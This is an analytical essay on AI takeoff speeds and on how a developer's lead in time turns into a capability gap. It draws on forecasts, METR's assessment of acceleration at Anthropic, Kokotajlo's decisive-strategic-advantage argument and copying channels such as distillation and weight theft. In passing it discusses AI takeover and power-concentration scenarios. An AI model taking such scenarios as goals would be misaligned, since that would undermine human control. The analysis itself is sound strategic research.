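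Ord focuses on how long it takes to go round the loop once, which he calls the *generation time*. In the 30-month example, infinitely many doublings fit into a finite time because they get shorter without limit. But if AI has to train a new model before it can benefit from its discoveries, and training takes three months, then by the fifth doubling, software would have to double in less time than one training run. Ord proves that capabilities can grow to infinity in a finite time only if the generation time shrinks towards zero quickly enough. He thinks it very unlikely that the generation time could get arbitrarily close to zero.

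Growth can be faster than exponential even if every round of improvement takes the same time, because each round can bring a bigger improvement than the last. Suppose every round takes three months, and four successive rounds multiply software's efficiency by 2, 4, 8 and 16. After a year, the software is 1,024 times as efficient. Ord's argument is therefore strong against Bostrom's transitions of hours or days, but weak against one of six months or a year.

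Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, reaches a similar conclusion with a different model. If each improvement leads to twice as much further improvement in the next development cycle, and a cycle takes three months, the extra progress can double no faster than every three months, however many chips the company has. To go faster, the company would have to shorten the cycle, which Eth and Davidson think it could do. If training became 30 times as efficient, a company could use part of that gain to finish training in a third of the time and the rest to train a model ten times as large. Fine-tuning a model or building better tools for it also takes much less time than training a new model from scratch.

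### Christiano's slow takeoff

In the 2018 essay *Takeoff speeds*, Paul Christiano argued that before anyone builds an extremely powerful AI, someone will build one that is slightly worse, and before that one slightly worse again. Christiano expected these earlier systems to speed up research and the economy, so that the most powerful one would arrive in a world already changing quickly. Christiano defined a slow takeoff as one in which world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year.

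The usual objection is that intelligence might work only once all its parts are in place. Human brains are not very different from chimpanzee brains, yet only humans went to the Moon. Christiano replied that evolution did not select chimpanzees for their ability to develop technology, so it could leave a large improvement unused. AI developers try to make every model as useful as possible, so they would be less likely to miss one.

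The essay gives good reasons to doubt a sudden jump, but progress can be smooth and still very fast, and Christiano seems to think it will be. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, Christiano now expects very rapid progress very soon and thinks AI could take over within six to twelve months. The 2018 prediction about output may well turn out wrong, since doubling in four years takes growth of 19% a year and the world economy is growing far more slowly. The prediction that research would speed up before AI could do all of it looks much better.

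### What happened at Anthropic

The best evidence for this speed-up is an assessment METR published on November 5, 2026. METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic studying internal data and interviewing about fifteen employees. They concluded that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. The main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which METR estimated a rate of improvement 1.9 times the earlier one (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

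The result depends on how one analyzes the scores. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) points out that other reasonable choices give anything from 1.1 to 2.9 times, and that including other developers' models lowers the estimate to 1.4. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration, and it found no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from speeding up further over the next year. Outsiders can't properly check either judgment because of Anthropic's redactions.

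If AI has really doubled the pace of AI progress, it must have multiplied researchers' effective labor by much more than two, as Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Progress comes from better software and more computing power, and AI is speeding up only the software, so software must be improving two to three times as fast as before. Finding better software takes both labor and experiments. If the two matter equally and computing power for experiments grows no faster than before, effective labor has to rise by the square of the speed-up, or four to nine times. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, which brings Cotra's estimate to about ten. Anthropic's staff informally put it at about twelve. Cotra thinks that simply extrapolating this acceleration leads to superintelligence within a year.

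The doubling is weaker evidence about r, because progress can speed up without any feedback, for example when someone discovers a new method. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures in April and attributed it to reasoning models. METR also thinks factors other than AI contributed in late 2025. Burtsev shows that more chips or staff can make progress faster without making it self-amplifying, and that a self-amplifying process can look ordinary at first. To distinguish self-amplifying progress from other speed-ups, someone would have to measure over several development cycles whether each improvement added more to the next than growing difficulty took away. METR's findings therefore show that AI can speed up research a lot before it automates all of it, but whether the speed-up will become self-amplifying is still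 unknown.

Even so, the doubling makes it harder to argue for a long transition, because six years of progress at the old pace would take three, even without further acceleration.

### When it starts and how long it lasts

Most published forecasts give a date when AI will reach some level, not the time it will take to get from one level to another. *Quickly, There's No Time* lists half a dozen things that people call "timelines", including human extinction and the first AI with a particular ability. To estimate the length of the transition from a forecast of "superintelligence in 2028", a reader also needs to know when the same forecaster expects human-level AI.

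*Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) gives forecasts from members of the AI Futures Project, which wrote AI 2027. All of them now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" to arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. They define this as AI so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than have the best human researchers in the world and no AI. Their separate methods for dating this milestone gave results between February 2027 and mid-2028, and METR's assessment was the biggest single reason their forecasts changed. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will be better than top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

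These forecasters think both milestones could well fall in 2027, so they must see a good chance that the two will be less than a year apart. The whole transition would take somewhat longer. It begins when an AI first matches human researchers, somewhat before the superhuman researcher arrives, and ends when AI greatly exceeds top experts rather than just outperforming them. Mowshowitz thinks a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 is somewhat less likely than not, and worries that some people now treat full superintelligence that year as the default.

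Slower AI progress could both delay the transition and lengthen it. The original AI 2027 scenario had AI go from automating all coding to superintelligence during 2027. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that progress on quantitative measures was running at about 65% of the predicted pace. If that pace continued, the same stretch would last from late 2027 to mid-2029, or about a year and a half instead of one year. Eth and Davidson also point out that the sooner AI automates research, the more easy improvements will be left for it to find, so an early transition is more likely to be short.

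According to Davidson and Houlden, the researchers Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett doubted in 2025 that a software explosion would last for more than one factor of ten, which is about one progress-year at the recent rate of progress. If superintelligence takes six progress-years, the other five would have to come at a more ordinary pace or wait for better chips, and the transition would take several years. The disagreement about length is therefore largely about how soon software improvements run out.

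A transition of one to three years fits this evidence best. At the pace METR measured, it would take three years, and any further acceleration would shorten that. Six months is possible if software progress keeps accelerating through most of the six progress-years. Five years is possible if software stalls early and further progress has to wait for new chip factories, or if superintelligence is much further from human level than six progress-years. People could also choose to slow the transition down. Eth and Davidson suggest that governments and companies might put up barriers whenever progress got frighteningly fast and remove them when it slowed, as governments did with lockdowns during the COVID pandemic.

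## Turning a lead in time into a gap in capability

Suppose the follower in the example does exactly what the leader did, three months later. On any given day its AI is as good as the leader's was three months earlier, so the capability gap equals the progress the leader has made in the last three months. The same lead therefore produces a small gap while AI improves slowly and a large one once it improves quickly. *AI 2027 Thoughts*, a commentary on the *AI 2027* scenario, gives this as a reason to distrust the intuition that three months is a small lead.

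### From months to progress-years

If AI improves at a steady pace throughout the transition, the conversion is simple:

capability gap = L × D / T

L is the lead in years, T is the length of the transition in years, and D is the number of progress-years between human-level AI and superintelligence. D / T is the pace of progress, so L × D / T is the amount of progress made during the lead.

The examples below use a D of 10, purely as an illustration. The last section's rough estimate of six progress-years was for superintelligence in research, and exceeding people in virtually every domain could take more. In a six-month transition, AI gains 20 progress-years per year, so a three-month lead is a gap of 5 progress-years. In a five-year transition, it gains 2 per year, so the same lead is a gap of 0.5. If D were 6, the gaps would be 3 and 0.3. The first gap is ten times the second for any value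 of D.

| Length of the transition | Progress-years per year | Gap from a 3-month lead | Gap from a 7-month lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 20 | 5 | More than 10 |
| 1 year | 10 | 2.5 | 5.8 |
| 3 years | 3.3 | 0.8 | 1.9 |
| 5 years | 2 | 0.5 | 1.2 |

Public estimates of Anthropic's lead over Moonshot go up to seven months. If the transition from human-level AI to superintelligence took six months, a leader seven months ahead would finish it a month before the follower started, so the gap in capability would be slightly more than the entire transition.

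The bottom row describes a world much like the present one. METR found that Anthropic's models were already improving about twice as fast as before, or by roughly two progress-years per year. At that pace, a three-month lead amounts to half a progress-year today and would amount to the same at the end of a steady five-year transition, so reaching human level would not widen the capability gap.

By contrast, the gap opens very quickly in the six-month transition. Suppose each developer gains two progress-years per year until it automates its research, and 20 per year afterwards. The table shows how many progress-years past human level each developer is.

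| Months since the leader reached human level | Leader | Follower | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| 6 | 10 | 5 | 5 |

The follower stays three months behind, but the capability gap grows tenfold in the first three months, when only the leader has automated its research. The gap then stays the same, because both are moving at the new pace.

The formula uses the average pace of the whole transition, but the gap on a given day depends only on the pace during the last L years, which matters if progress is uneven. For example, if a five-year transition brings 5 progress-years in the first four and a half years and another 5 in the last six months, a three-month lead at the end is worth 2.5 progress-years, five times what the formula gives.

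### What acceleration adds

When progress keeps speeding up, it is easier to compare the two developers by a ratio, here the ratio of their AI software efficiencies. The same mathematics applies to anything that grows.

Under exponential growth, efficiency doubles in a fixed time, so the ratio between the leader's efficiency and the follower's stays constant. If software doubles in efficiency every six months, a three-month lead is half a doubling, and the leader's software is 1.4 times as efficient as the follower's. If it doubles every month, the same lead is three doublings, and the leader's software is 8 times as efficient. A given lead in time is therefore more valuable when growth is faster.

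Under *hyperbolic* growth, the growth rate itself keeps rising, and the curve would become vertical on some definite date. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) uses a curve of this kind for whole economies:

Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)

Y₀ is the starting level and k is a constant that sets the speed. The curve becomes vertical when kY₀t reaches 1. Rearranging the equation shows that Y is inversely proportional to the time left until that date, so whenever the time left halves, Y doubles. A follower on the same path always has L longer to go than the leader. The ratio between them is therefore

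leader ÷ follower = (time left + L) ÷ time left = 1 + L ÷ time left

where "time left" is the leader's. A 90-day lead gives the leader a ratio of 2 to 1 with 90 days left and 10 to 1 with 10 days left.

That curve is one of the gentler ones that become vertical. The software feedback in the last section produces a steeper curve if its parameter r is 1.5. Each doubling of efficiency then takes 21% less time than the one before, so efficiency doubles three times while the time left halves. The ratio for this curve is therefore the cube of the ratio above.

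| Time left on the leader's path | Ratio from a 90-day lead, Forethought's curve | Ratio from a 90-day lead, r = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 1.05 | 1.2 |
| 1 year | 1.25 | 1.9 |
| 90 days | 2 | 8 |
| 30 days | 4 | 64 |
| 10 days | 10 | 1,000 |

Software efficiency has recently grown about tenfold per progress-year, so a ratio of 1,000 is a gap of roughly three progress-years. On either curve, the lead gives almost no advantage for years and then a very large one within weeks. Rivals would be right to judge the leader harmless a year before the end, but that would soon stop being true.

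The bottom rows are the least reliable. Real progress can't become vertical, and Ord's point about generation time suggests that it would fall behind the curve well before then. If training a new model takes three months, efficiency can't follow the curve through its last ten days. The evidence also leaves open whether progress would be hyperbolic at all. A ratio of 2 or 8 to 1 from a three-month lead is easier to believe than 1,000 to 1.

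Detailed scenarios can still produce very large gaps. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote AI 2027, described that scenario's gaps in a LessWrong discussion of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?*. When the leader's algorithms are improving 100 times as fast as normal, the AI of a project six months behind is still not as good as top human researchers. Kokotajlo roughly estimated that later in the scenario, AI speeds up the leader's research about 100 times as much as it speeds up research at a project six months behind.

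Tom Davidson of Forethought estimated in the same discussion that six months of such an explosion would increase effective compute (computing power adjusted for better software) by about six factors of ten. That is about six progress-years, so a three-month lead at the same average pace would be about three progress-years, somewhat less than the 5 in the illustration but of the same order of magnitude.

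Kokotajlo gave a much larger figure, saying that if everything were moving 100 times as fast, a six-month lead would be like a 50-year lead in military technology. His figure measures years of ordinary technological progress across the whole economy, while Davidson's measures AI progress. It also requires the pace to have been 100 times normal for all six months. If the pace has only just reached that level, the last six months produced much less than 50 years' worth of progress.

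### When the leader levels off

Growth can't continue forever, and once the leader stops improving, the follower catches up. If both follow the same path, this takes exactly as long as the original lead. Suppose that in the six-month transition, AI stops improving when it reaches superintelligence. The leader gets there in month 6, when the follower is 5 progress-years behind. The follower closes that gap by month 9 because it goes through the same acceleration three months later.

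Forethought argues that a country that has outgrown the rest will eventually reach the limits of technology, and that the others will then catch up unless it has secured a lasting advantage, such as control of most of the resources in space. The leader could reach a limit much sooner if a software intelligence explosion runs out of improvements on the available chips. Davidson expects that other countries would then soon have access to roughly equally good AI. Kokotajlo thinks the leader would by then be too far into an industrial expansion for this to help them much. They disagree about what the leader could build during its lead, which depends as much on economics as on AI.

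Two developers reach the same ceiling only if they have the same resources. A follower with a tenth of the leader's chips can eventually have equally good software, but it can run only a tenth as many copies. Even after the ceiling lets the follower catch up in software, the leader keeps its advantage in chips for as long as the follower can't get more.

### How long the leader has superintelligence to itself

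If the leader and the follower take identical paths, the leader has superintelligence alone for exactly as long as its lead. A three-month lead gives it three months alone, whether the transition from human-level AI to superintelligence takes six months or five years. The length of the transition does change three other things.

One factor is how far behind the follower is when the leader reaches superintelligence. After the six-month transition, the follower's AI is only halfway from human level to superintelligence. After a steady five-year transition, it is 95% of the way there. The leader in the second case has the world's only superintelligence, but only because the follower's AI is just short of the threshold for superintelligence.

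The leader's advantage also depends on how much it can do in the three months. If progress continued at the same pace, it would gain another 5 progress-years after the short transition and half a progress-year after the long one. Its AI might also do years' worth of other research. But a factory that takes a year to build won't help within three months unless AI also finds a way to build it faster. The same is true of anything that has to wait for a court or a parliament. So the leader's advantage in this period is larger in activities that depend mostly on thought and computation.

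The length of the transition also determines how long others have to close the gap before it ends. If the follower reaches human level three months after the leader, a six-month transition gives it three months to do what the leader did in six, so it has to go twice as fast to catch up. In a five-year transition it has 57 months to do what the leader did in 60, so being about 5% faster is enough. Ordinary luck could provide that, such as a better idea or a failed training run at the leading company. Governments would have the same six months or five years to notice what was happening and respond.

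A three-month lead at the start of a five-year transition doesn't reliably predict who will be ahead at the end, because the leader could just as easily lose three months along the way as gain them. In a six-month transition, the original order is more likely to last, because a small difference in speed has less time to change it.

The assumption that developers follow identical paths also ignores differences in their strengths. A commenter on *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (2021), Kokotajlo's reassessment of an earlier argument, suggested that each ability improves in a burst once someone starts pursuing it successfully. Developers with different strengths would then move ahead in different fields. One could be three months ahead in AI research but behind in cyberattack or robotics, so no single gap would describe its position.

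### Kokotajlo's argument about gradual takeoffs

The argument Kokotajlo was reassessing, from *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (2019), is a well-known case that a modest lead could be enough even in a gradual takeoff. Kokotajlo accepted for the sake of argument Christiano's expectation that the future would be "like the Industrial Revolution but 10x-100x faster", and still gave at least a 30% chance that one project would be able to gain a decisive strategic advantage. Many people had taken Christiano's view to mean that no single project could dominate, because progress would be continuous and shared among many projects.

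The argument begins with the history of war. Kokotajlo thought that several times in the last 300 years, the strongest country could have conquered the whole world as it had been thirty years before. Iron-hulled steamships, for example, made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860. He guessed that the Germany of 1939 would have had about as large an advantage over the entire world of 1910 as a chess player has over an opponent rated 400 points lower. A player with that advantage wins about 90% of the time. No country conquered everyone, because its rivals were never thirty years behind.

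If technology improves 10 to 100 times as fast, thirty years of progress at the old rate would take between 0.3 and 3 years. Leads of that length are common in technology, so a project that could hold one through the takeoff might be as far ahead as a country with a thirty-year lead in the industrial era. Kokotajlo ran the L × D / T conversion backwards, starting with the gap and working out the lead that would produce it. This calculation doesn't show whether a thirty-year gap is enough, which depends on how wars and economies work.

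The argument also requires that a project can keep its lead for several years. Christiano objected that a small group does research more slowly than the rest of the world combined, which would seem to rule this out. Kokotajlo answered with a model in which projects discover ideas and either publish them or keep them secret. Each project can use all the published ideas and its own secret ones. If the world has published 900 ideas, the leader has 60 secret ones and the runner-up has 40, then the leader can use 960 ideas and the runner-up 940. The leader is ahead although it discovered only a small fraction of the ideas, and it can stay ahead without doing research faster than the rest of the world combined.

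Kokotajlo imagined that early in the takeoff, the leading companies would keep their discoveries secret while still using public research, with funding from investors or governments. Leaks and spying would not become 10 to 100 times as common, because they depend on people. The Soviet Union had spies in the Manhattan Project and still needed four more years to build a bomb. The leader starts a year ahead, and its lead shrinks to six months partway through the takeoff. Kokotajlo thought six months at that point would equal a lead of 15 to 150 years in the Industrial Revolution.

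### Leads in ideas and leads in time

Within a few months Kokotajlo noticed a mistake, which he explained in the *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*. He had confused a lead in clock time with a lead in ideas, meaning the number of ideas the leader has and the follower lacks. The model showed that a lead in ideas could grow, but the argument depended on a lead in clock time lasting.

Kokotajlo compares the projects to two identical cars accelerating up a ramp onto a highway, one three seconds behind the other. The distance between them grows as they speed up, but the second car stays three seconds behind. The distance represents the lead in ideas, and the three seconds represent the lead in clock time. This is the case of identical paths described above, and it applies if every project keeps all its ideas secret.

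Suppose that only 10% of the leader's new ideas come from its own research and the other 90% are public. In the car comparison, the public ideas are a strong wind that pushes both cars equally and provides 90% of the lead car's acceleration. Both cars end up much faster, but the wind does little to widen the gap between them. At the higher speed, the second car covers that gap in a fraction of a second.

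The model makes it possible to say how much the lead shrinks. Let p be the share of the leader's progress that comes from its own secret research, and suppose the general pace of progress rises by a factor of s. Public ideas reach both projects, so the gap in ideas grows only through secret research. In percentage terms it grows p times as fast as the leader's total stock of ideas. In the model, a project's pace is proportional to its stock of ideas, so by the time the pace has risen s-fold, the stock has too. The results are:

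new gap in ideas = old gap × s^p

new lead in clock time = old lead × s^(p − 1)

The next table applies this to a 90-day lead when the pace rises from one progress-year per year to ten. Before the speed-up, the lead equals 0.25 progress-years.

| Share of the leader's progress from its own secret research | Lead after the speed-up | Capability gap, in progress-years |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 90 days | 2.5 |
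| 50% | 28 days | 0.8 |
| 30% | 18 days | 0.5 |
| 10% | 11 days | 0.3 |

In Kokotajlo's 90% public case, a three-month lead shrinks to a week and a half, while the gap in capability grows slightly, from 0.25 to 0.3 progress-years. But the original argument required the lead to stay at three months as the pace of progress rose, which would have made the gap ten times as large. Kokotajlo concluded that keeping a three-year lead throughout such a takeoff would be almost as hard as turning a three-year lead into a thirty-year one during the twentieth century.

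### What survives of the argument

Kokotajlo still thought that a lead of 0.3 to 3 years during a gradual takeoff would probably be enough, and that leads of that length were reasonably common before takeoff. But he gave up the claim that a project had a good chance of keeping one. He said the core argument had been overturned and now pointed to "something close to the opposite conclusion". If many projects contribute to progress, its acceleration makes a single winner less likely.

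One reader asked whether the ability to dominate would depend on the lead in ideas rather than the lead in time. Kokotajlo said it might, and called his own model "a bit janky". The reader's version is better, because what a leader can do to a rival at any given time depends on how much better its AI systems are at that time. But the original argument still fails, because when most progress is public, the gap in ideas barely grows and the leader gains little by either measure.

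The correction leaves open how much of the progress would come from the leader. Kokotajlo thought that doing 30% of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably be enough to give a single company a decisive strategic advantage. The model gives less reason for confidence, because with a constant share of 30%, a tenfold speed-up only doubles the capability gap and cuts the lead in time to a fifth of its length. The leader's share would have to rise during the takeoff, as it might if the leader's AI did more and more of the world's research.

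This share probably depends on the kind of transition. Grace pointed out in her reading group that before the crossover, most of a project's improvement comes from the rest of the world, which suggests that the rest of the world is improving about as fast. After the crossover, most of it comes from the project's own AI, and the project can keep that work secret. Forethought expects a software intelligence explosion to concentrate power in one company or country by default. It expects a full-stack explosion, which also needs better chips and more factories, to be spread across many countries and industries.

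A six-month transition would almost have to be a software explosion, with most of the progress happening inside a few companies. Much as with the two cars without wind, the leader would keep most of a three-month lead while the gap in capability grew to several progress-years. A five-year transition would more likely have to wait for chips and factories that other companies supply, often to both the leader and the follower. The difference between the six-month and five-year versions of the example is therefore probably larger than the tenfold difference in the first table.

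The source of the progress also matters in the case of the five-year transition with a burst at the end. If the burst comes from the leader's own secret research, a three-month lead is worth 2.5 progress-years at the finish. If 90% of the burst comes from technology available to everyone, the same lead is worth about a third of a progress-year. AI 2027 is closer to the first case. In that scenario, China is only a few months behind as superintelligence approaches, and by default the leading country still gains a decisive technological and military advantage. Because so much of the research happens inside the leading company, this result doesn't depend on the step that Kokotajlo withdrew, though it does depend on the research staying inside the company.

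## How followers close the gap, and how fast

A leader benefits from its secret research only until followers obtain its ideas or rediscover them. Many people think this would not take long. The top developers are within a few months of each other, so several of them would probably automate AI research at about the same time. Each would then have a huge research workforce working on much the same problems with the same published knowledge, so the others would soon have most of what any one of them discovered.

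Suppose 100 useful ideas are within reach this quarter. The leader's AI finds 70 of them and a follower's AI finds 60, and the two searches are independent. On average, they find 42 of the same ideas, so the follower is missing 28 of the leader's ideas and has 18 that the leader is missing. If there are four such followers, only about two of the leader's ideas will be unknown to all of them. Followers who publish their ideas or hire from each other will then have nearly all of the leader's ideas.

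This is a good argument if developers arrive together. In the example, the leader is the only developer with automated researchers for the first three months. That hardly matters in a five-year transition, but it is half of a six-month one. The calculation also treats ideas as independent, but many ideas build on earlier ones. A leader that is three months ahead may be working on things its followers can't reach yet, which would reduce the overlap.

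In a student dissertation, *Possibilities and Implications of the Multi-AI Competition*, Wu (2022) points out that secrecy does not prevent independent discovery. Bostrom argued that even a rival who can watch the leader closely needs time to switch to the leader's approach. Wu accepts this but sees no reason why the switch must take long enough for the leader to win.

### The Hanson–Yudkowsky debate

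Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky argued about this in a long series of blog posts in late 2008. Hanson is an economist at George Mason University, and Yudkowsky co-founded what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on risks from AI. Both expected AI to transform the world, but they disagreed about whether its growth would be *local*, meaning that one project could improve so quickly by itself that it outgrew everyone else.

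Hanson thought this unlikely. In his view, most innovation consists of many small improvements by many people, and a mind's abilities come more from a large stock of knowledge and tools than from a few deep insights. No single project could produce all of that, he thought, so projects that traded and shared would beat one that worked alone. He also pointed to earlier economic transitions. Britain industrialized first and prospered, but knowledge and goods crossed borders, and other countries soon grew rich too.

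Yudkowsky thought AI would break this pattern because it could redesign itself, which no company or human brain can do. He compared self-improvement to a nuclear chain reaction, which dies out below a certain threshold and grows by itself above it. A project that crossed the threshold slightly before its rivals could be far ahead by the time they crossed it. He also doubted that AI projects would share much, since systems built on different designs couldn't easily use each other's parts.

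Hanson's account fits the history of AI since then much better. Developers have built on published research and on text from the same internet, and several have stayed close to one another in capability. Some evidence also supports his emphasis on content over design. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models with the public methods and public datasets of each year from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient over that period, and better model designs and training methods made it 3.7 times as efficient. Their models were far smaller than the leading companies' models, so the proportions may differ at full scale.

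Yudkowsky's point about incompatible designs has held up poorly, because any language model can be trained on text that another one writes. But his main argument was about what happens once AI does most of the work of improving AI. That stage is only beginning, so the small gaps between developers so far don't refute his argument.

### How long each kind of copying takes

The spread of the leader's knowledge or technology to others is called *diffusion*. It happens in several ways, which differ a lot in speed.

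Published ideas are immediately available to everyone. Followers usually need some months to work out an unpublished one, as they did with AlphaFold 2 and o1. Epoch AI compares this to the four-minute mile, because others put real effort into a thing once someone has shown that it is possible. Copying can also take much less compute. Epoch estimates that DeepSeek used about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train its reasoning model R1, and guesses that OpenAI used ten times as many for o1.

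Even a follower that understood a new method immediately might need another three months to train a model with it. Copying that takes at least that long can't do much to shorten a three-month lead, because the follower would have reached the same point by itself in that time. Copying is more useful to a follower that is a year behind.

Estimates of how quickly the compute needed for training falls help show how fast a follower with few chips can catch up. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* found that reaching a given level of ability takes about six times less training compute each year. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) looked only at the most efficient models to reach each level between 2023 and 2025, and found a yearly reduction of 16 to 60 times. The table shows how long a follower that trains with a tenth of the leader's compute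 would take to match a model the leader has today.

| Yearly fall in the compute needed | Wait for a tenfold fall |
|---|---|
| 6 times | 15 months |
| 16 times | 10 months |
| 60 times | 7 months |

A commenter on the LessWrong version of the MIRI post objected that the high figures come mainly from Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, whose developers used a great deal of compute to make up for inefficient methods. That makes the two models easy to match with less compute. This is a fair objection to using 60 as a measure of algorithmic progress. But it is still useful, when judging how long a lead will last, to know that a model trained this inefficiently gives its developer only a short lead.

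Researchers who change jobs can also tell their new employers which approaches work and, just as usefully, which ones failed. Recruiting someone takes months, after which they can explain an idea in an afternoon. It isn't obvious that this helps followers more than leaders. Epoch AI notes that researchers have moved from OpenAI to the smaller French company Mistral, but many more people leave universities for companies with far more chips. Junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, even after adjusting for the cost of living, and most Chinese researchers who go to American institutions stay there.

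*Distillation*, which means training one model on the outputs of another, is faster. A follower can start collecting outputs on the day the leader's model goes on sale, and training on them takes much less time than building a model from scratch. Only about 4 billion tokens (fragments of words) are enough to distill DeepSeek-R1, and Epoch thinks the Chinese developer MiniMax may have got 100 billion from Anthropic's Claude. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper on competition with China, accuses Chinese developers of using thousands of fraudulent accounts to collect outputs for distillation. Anthropic has an interest in the matter, but OpenAI and Google have complained about the same practice.

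Distillation has limits. When developers trained a 32-billion-parameter model on R1's outputs, it scored 62% on GPQA, a test of difficult science questions, compared with 72% for R1. A distilled model with 1.5 billion parameters scored only 34%. Distilled models may also do better on well-known benchmarks than in general use. A follower still needs its own reinforcement learning to develop strong reasoning. Epoch roughly estimates that distillation can cut the compute a follower needs severalfold, but probably not tenfold. Distillation also can't take the follower past the model it is copying.

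Followers can also use the leader's model for their own research, which Anthropic says Chinese developers already do. This requires no copying, so it helps as soon as they have access. It could become the most important way to catch up once AI reaches human level. If the leader in the example sells its human-level AI one month after building it, the follower can automate its own research two months before it could have built such an AI itself. Governments have begun to treat such access as a security matter. The Council on Foreign Relations article *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* reports that in June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest frontier models.

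Finally, a state might steal the model itself by taking its weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, cite a five-level security scale whose top level means withstanding the best-funded states. They report that AI companies were generally thought to be at level two or three, and that no quick fix would get them to four or five within a few months.

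A successful theft would briefly cut the lead to almost nothing, but the leader would keep working after the model was copied. In the six-month transition, a model stolen a month earlier would be on average 1.7 progress-years out of date. The thief would also need enough chips to run the model and enough skill to improve it. Still, theft would be worth much more after human-level AI than before it, because the thief would get a research workforce along with the product.

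### Whether chips or ideas matter more

Followers can get ideas and models through these channels, but not chips, so it matters how much of a lead comes from each. Kaplan writes that better algorithms account for most of the growth in AI capabilities in recent years. Anthropic used fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that were the best in the world at the time.

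An algorithmic lead can last as long as the leader keeps the idea behind it secret, because rivals can't catch up just by spending more. But an idea is easier to copy than a data center, and a single conversation may be enough to reveal it. The lead can then disappear very quickly. If the best models don't need extraordinary training runs, more followers can afford to use the idea once they have it.

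Kaplan also calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. This fits the small training runs, because developers need chips for the experiments that produce better algorithms. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) argues that Anthropic had good reason to give its researchers more chips as AI made them more productive. Allowing for that, Tadepalli attributes less than half of Anthropic's recent acceleration to AI, whereas METR had guessed 80%.

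Tadepalli uses a formula from Ryan Greenblatt in which the pace of software progress depends on both inputs:

pace of software progress ∝ labor^0.55 × research compute^0.45

If a follower has as many researchers as the leader but a tenth of the chips, its own research goes at 35% of the leader's pace, though some copying could make up the difference. A chip shortage is much more damaging if AI does all the research, because the researchers run on chips too. The follower then has a tenth of the labor as well as a tenth of the compute, and its pace falls to 10%.

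Copied ideas may also be worth less to a follower with few chips. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives a hypothetical example of a method that makes a small training run 1.1 times as efficient and a very large one 4 times as efficient. A small developer that stole this method would gain very little from it.

Some followers could get more chips more easily than others. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that OpenAI used 10–15% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and that the five best-equipped developers together probably used less than half. A rich or government-backed American follower could therefore get many more chips without waiting for new production. A Chinese follower would find this harder. Anthropic cites an estimate that Huawei will produce only 4% as much computing power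 as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027, although Chinese developers also smuggle in American chips and rent them in other countries.

Kaplan's finding therefore makes a lead harder to keep against a follower that has plenty of chips and needs only the ideas. It makes less difference against a follower short of chips, and automating research would probably make a lead over that follower easier to keep.

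### Could self-improvement make a lead permanent?

In an early 2025 essay on export controls, Dario Amodei suggested that a temporary lead in AI could become a durable one. If China couldn't get enough chips, the United States might pull ahead for a time, then extend its lead by using AI to help build better AI. Amodei presented this only as a possibility, but Anthropic put it more firmly in 2026, saying that an advantage in compute "compounds into algorithmic advantage" and then into a lasting lead. It thought the United States could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months by closing the gaps in its chip controls and stopping distillation.

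The economist Parker Whitfill objected that self-improvement might help the follower instead. Suppose OpenAI trains GPT-6, which trains GPT-7, which trains GPT-8. A follower could then use GPT-8 to train GPT-9, skipping most of the cost of the earlier models, and might even end up ahead. To prevent this, OpenAI would have to stop GPT-8 from helping competitors, and Whitfill asked whether anyone had explained how it could do so, legally or technically.

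Part of this objection is too strong. OpenAI also has GPT-8, and had it first. If it releases GPT-8 a month after finishing it, and both companies take equally long to train GPT-9 once they have GPT-8, the follower finishes a month later. So buying the leader's model can shrink the lead to the length of the release delay, but to get ahead, the follower needs something else, such as more chips or a better idea. Cutting the lead from three months to one would still reduce the average gap in the six-month transition from 5 progress-years to 1.7.

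The best reply to Whitfill is that the leader needn't release GPT-8. It could keep its best general model for its own research and sell weaker models, narrow ones, or finished products that AI has designed. It could also limit each customer's usage, since running thousands of AI researchers takes a great many queries. OpenAI already hides its models' full reasoning from customers so that competitors can't train on it. None of these measures requires a law or a model that can identify competitors.

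This reply works if the leader can afford to stop selling its best model. AI companies pay for chips partly with revenue from their models, so the leader would give up a lot of money. If a rival only a few weeks behind sells its own model, the leader loses its customers and the follower gets its automated researchers anyway. A leader could probably hold out through a six-month transition, especially if its investors understood what was at stake, but it is much harder to see a company doing so for five years.

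Amodei's claim is therefore plausible if the transition is short and the leader is well ahead of every other seller. When two companies are as close as Anthropic and OpenAI are now, Whitfill's objection seems stronger, because a follower can buy from whichever one is willing to sell.

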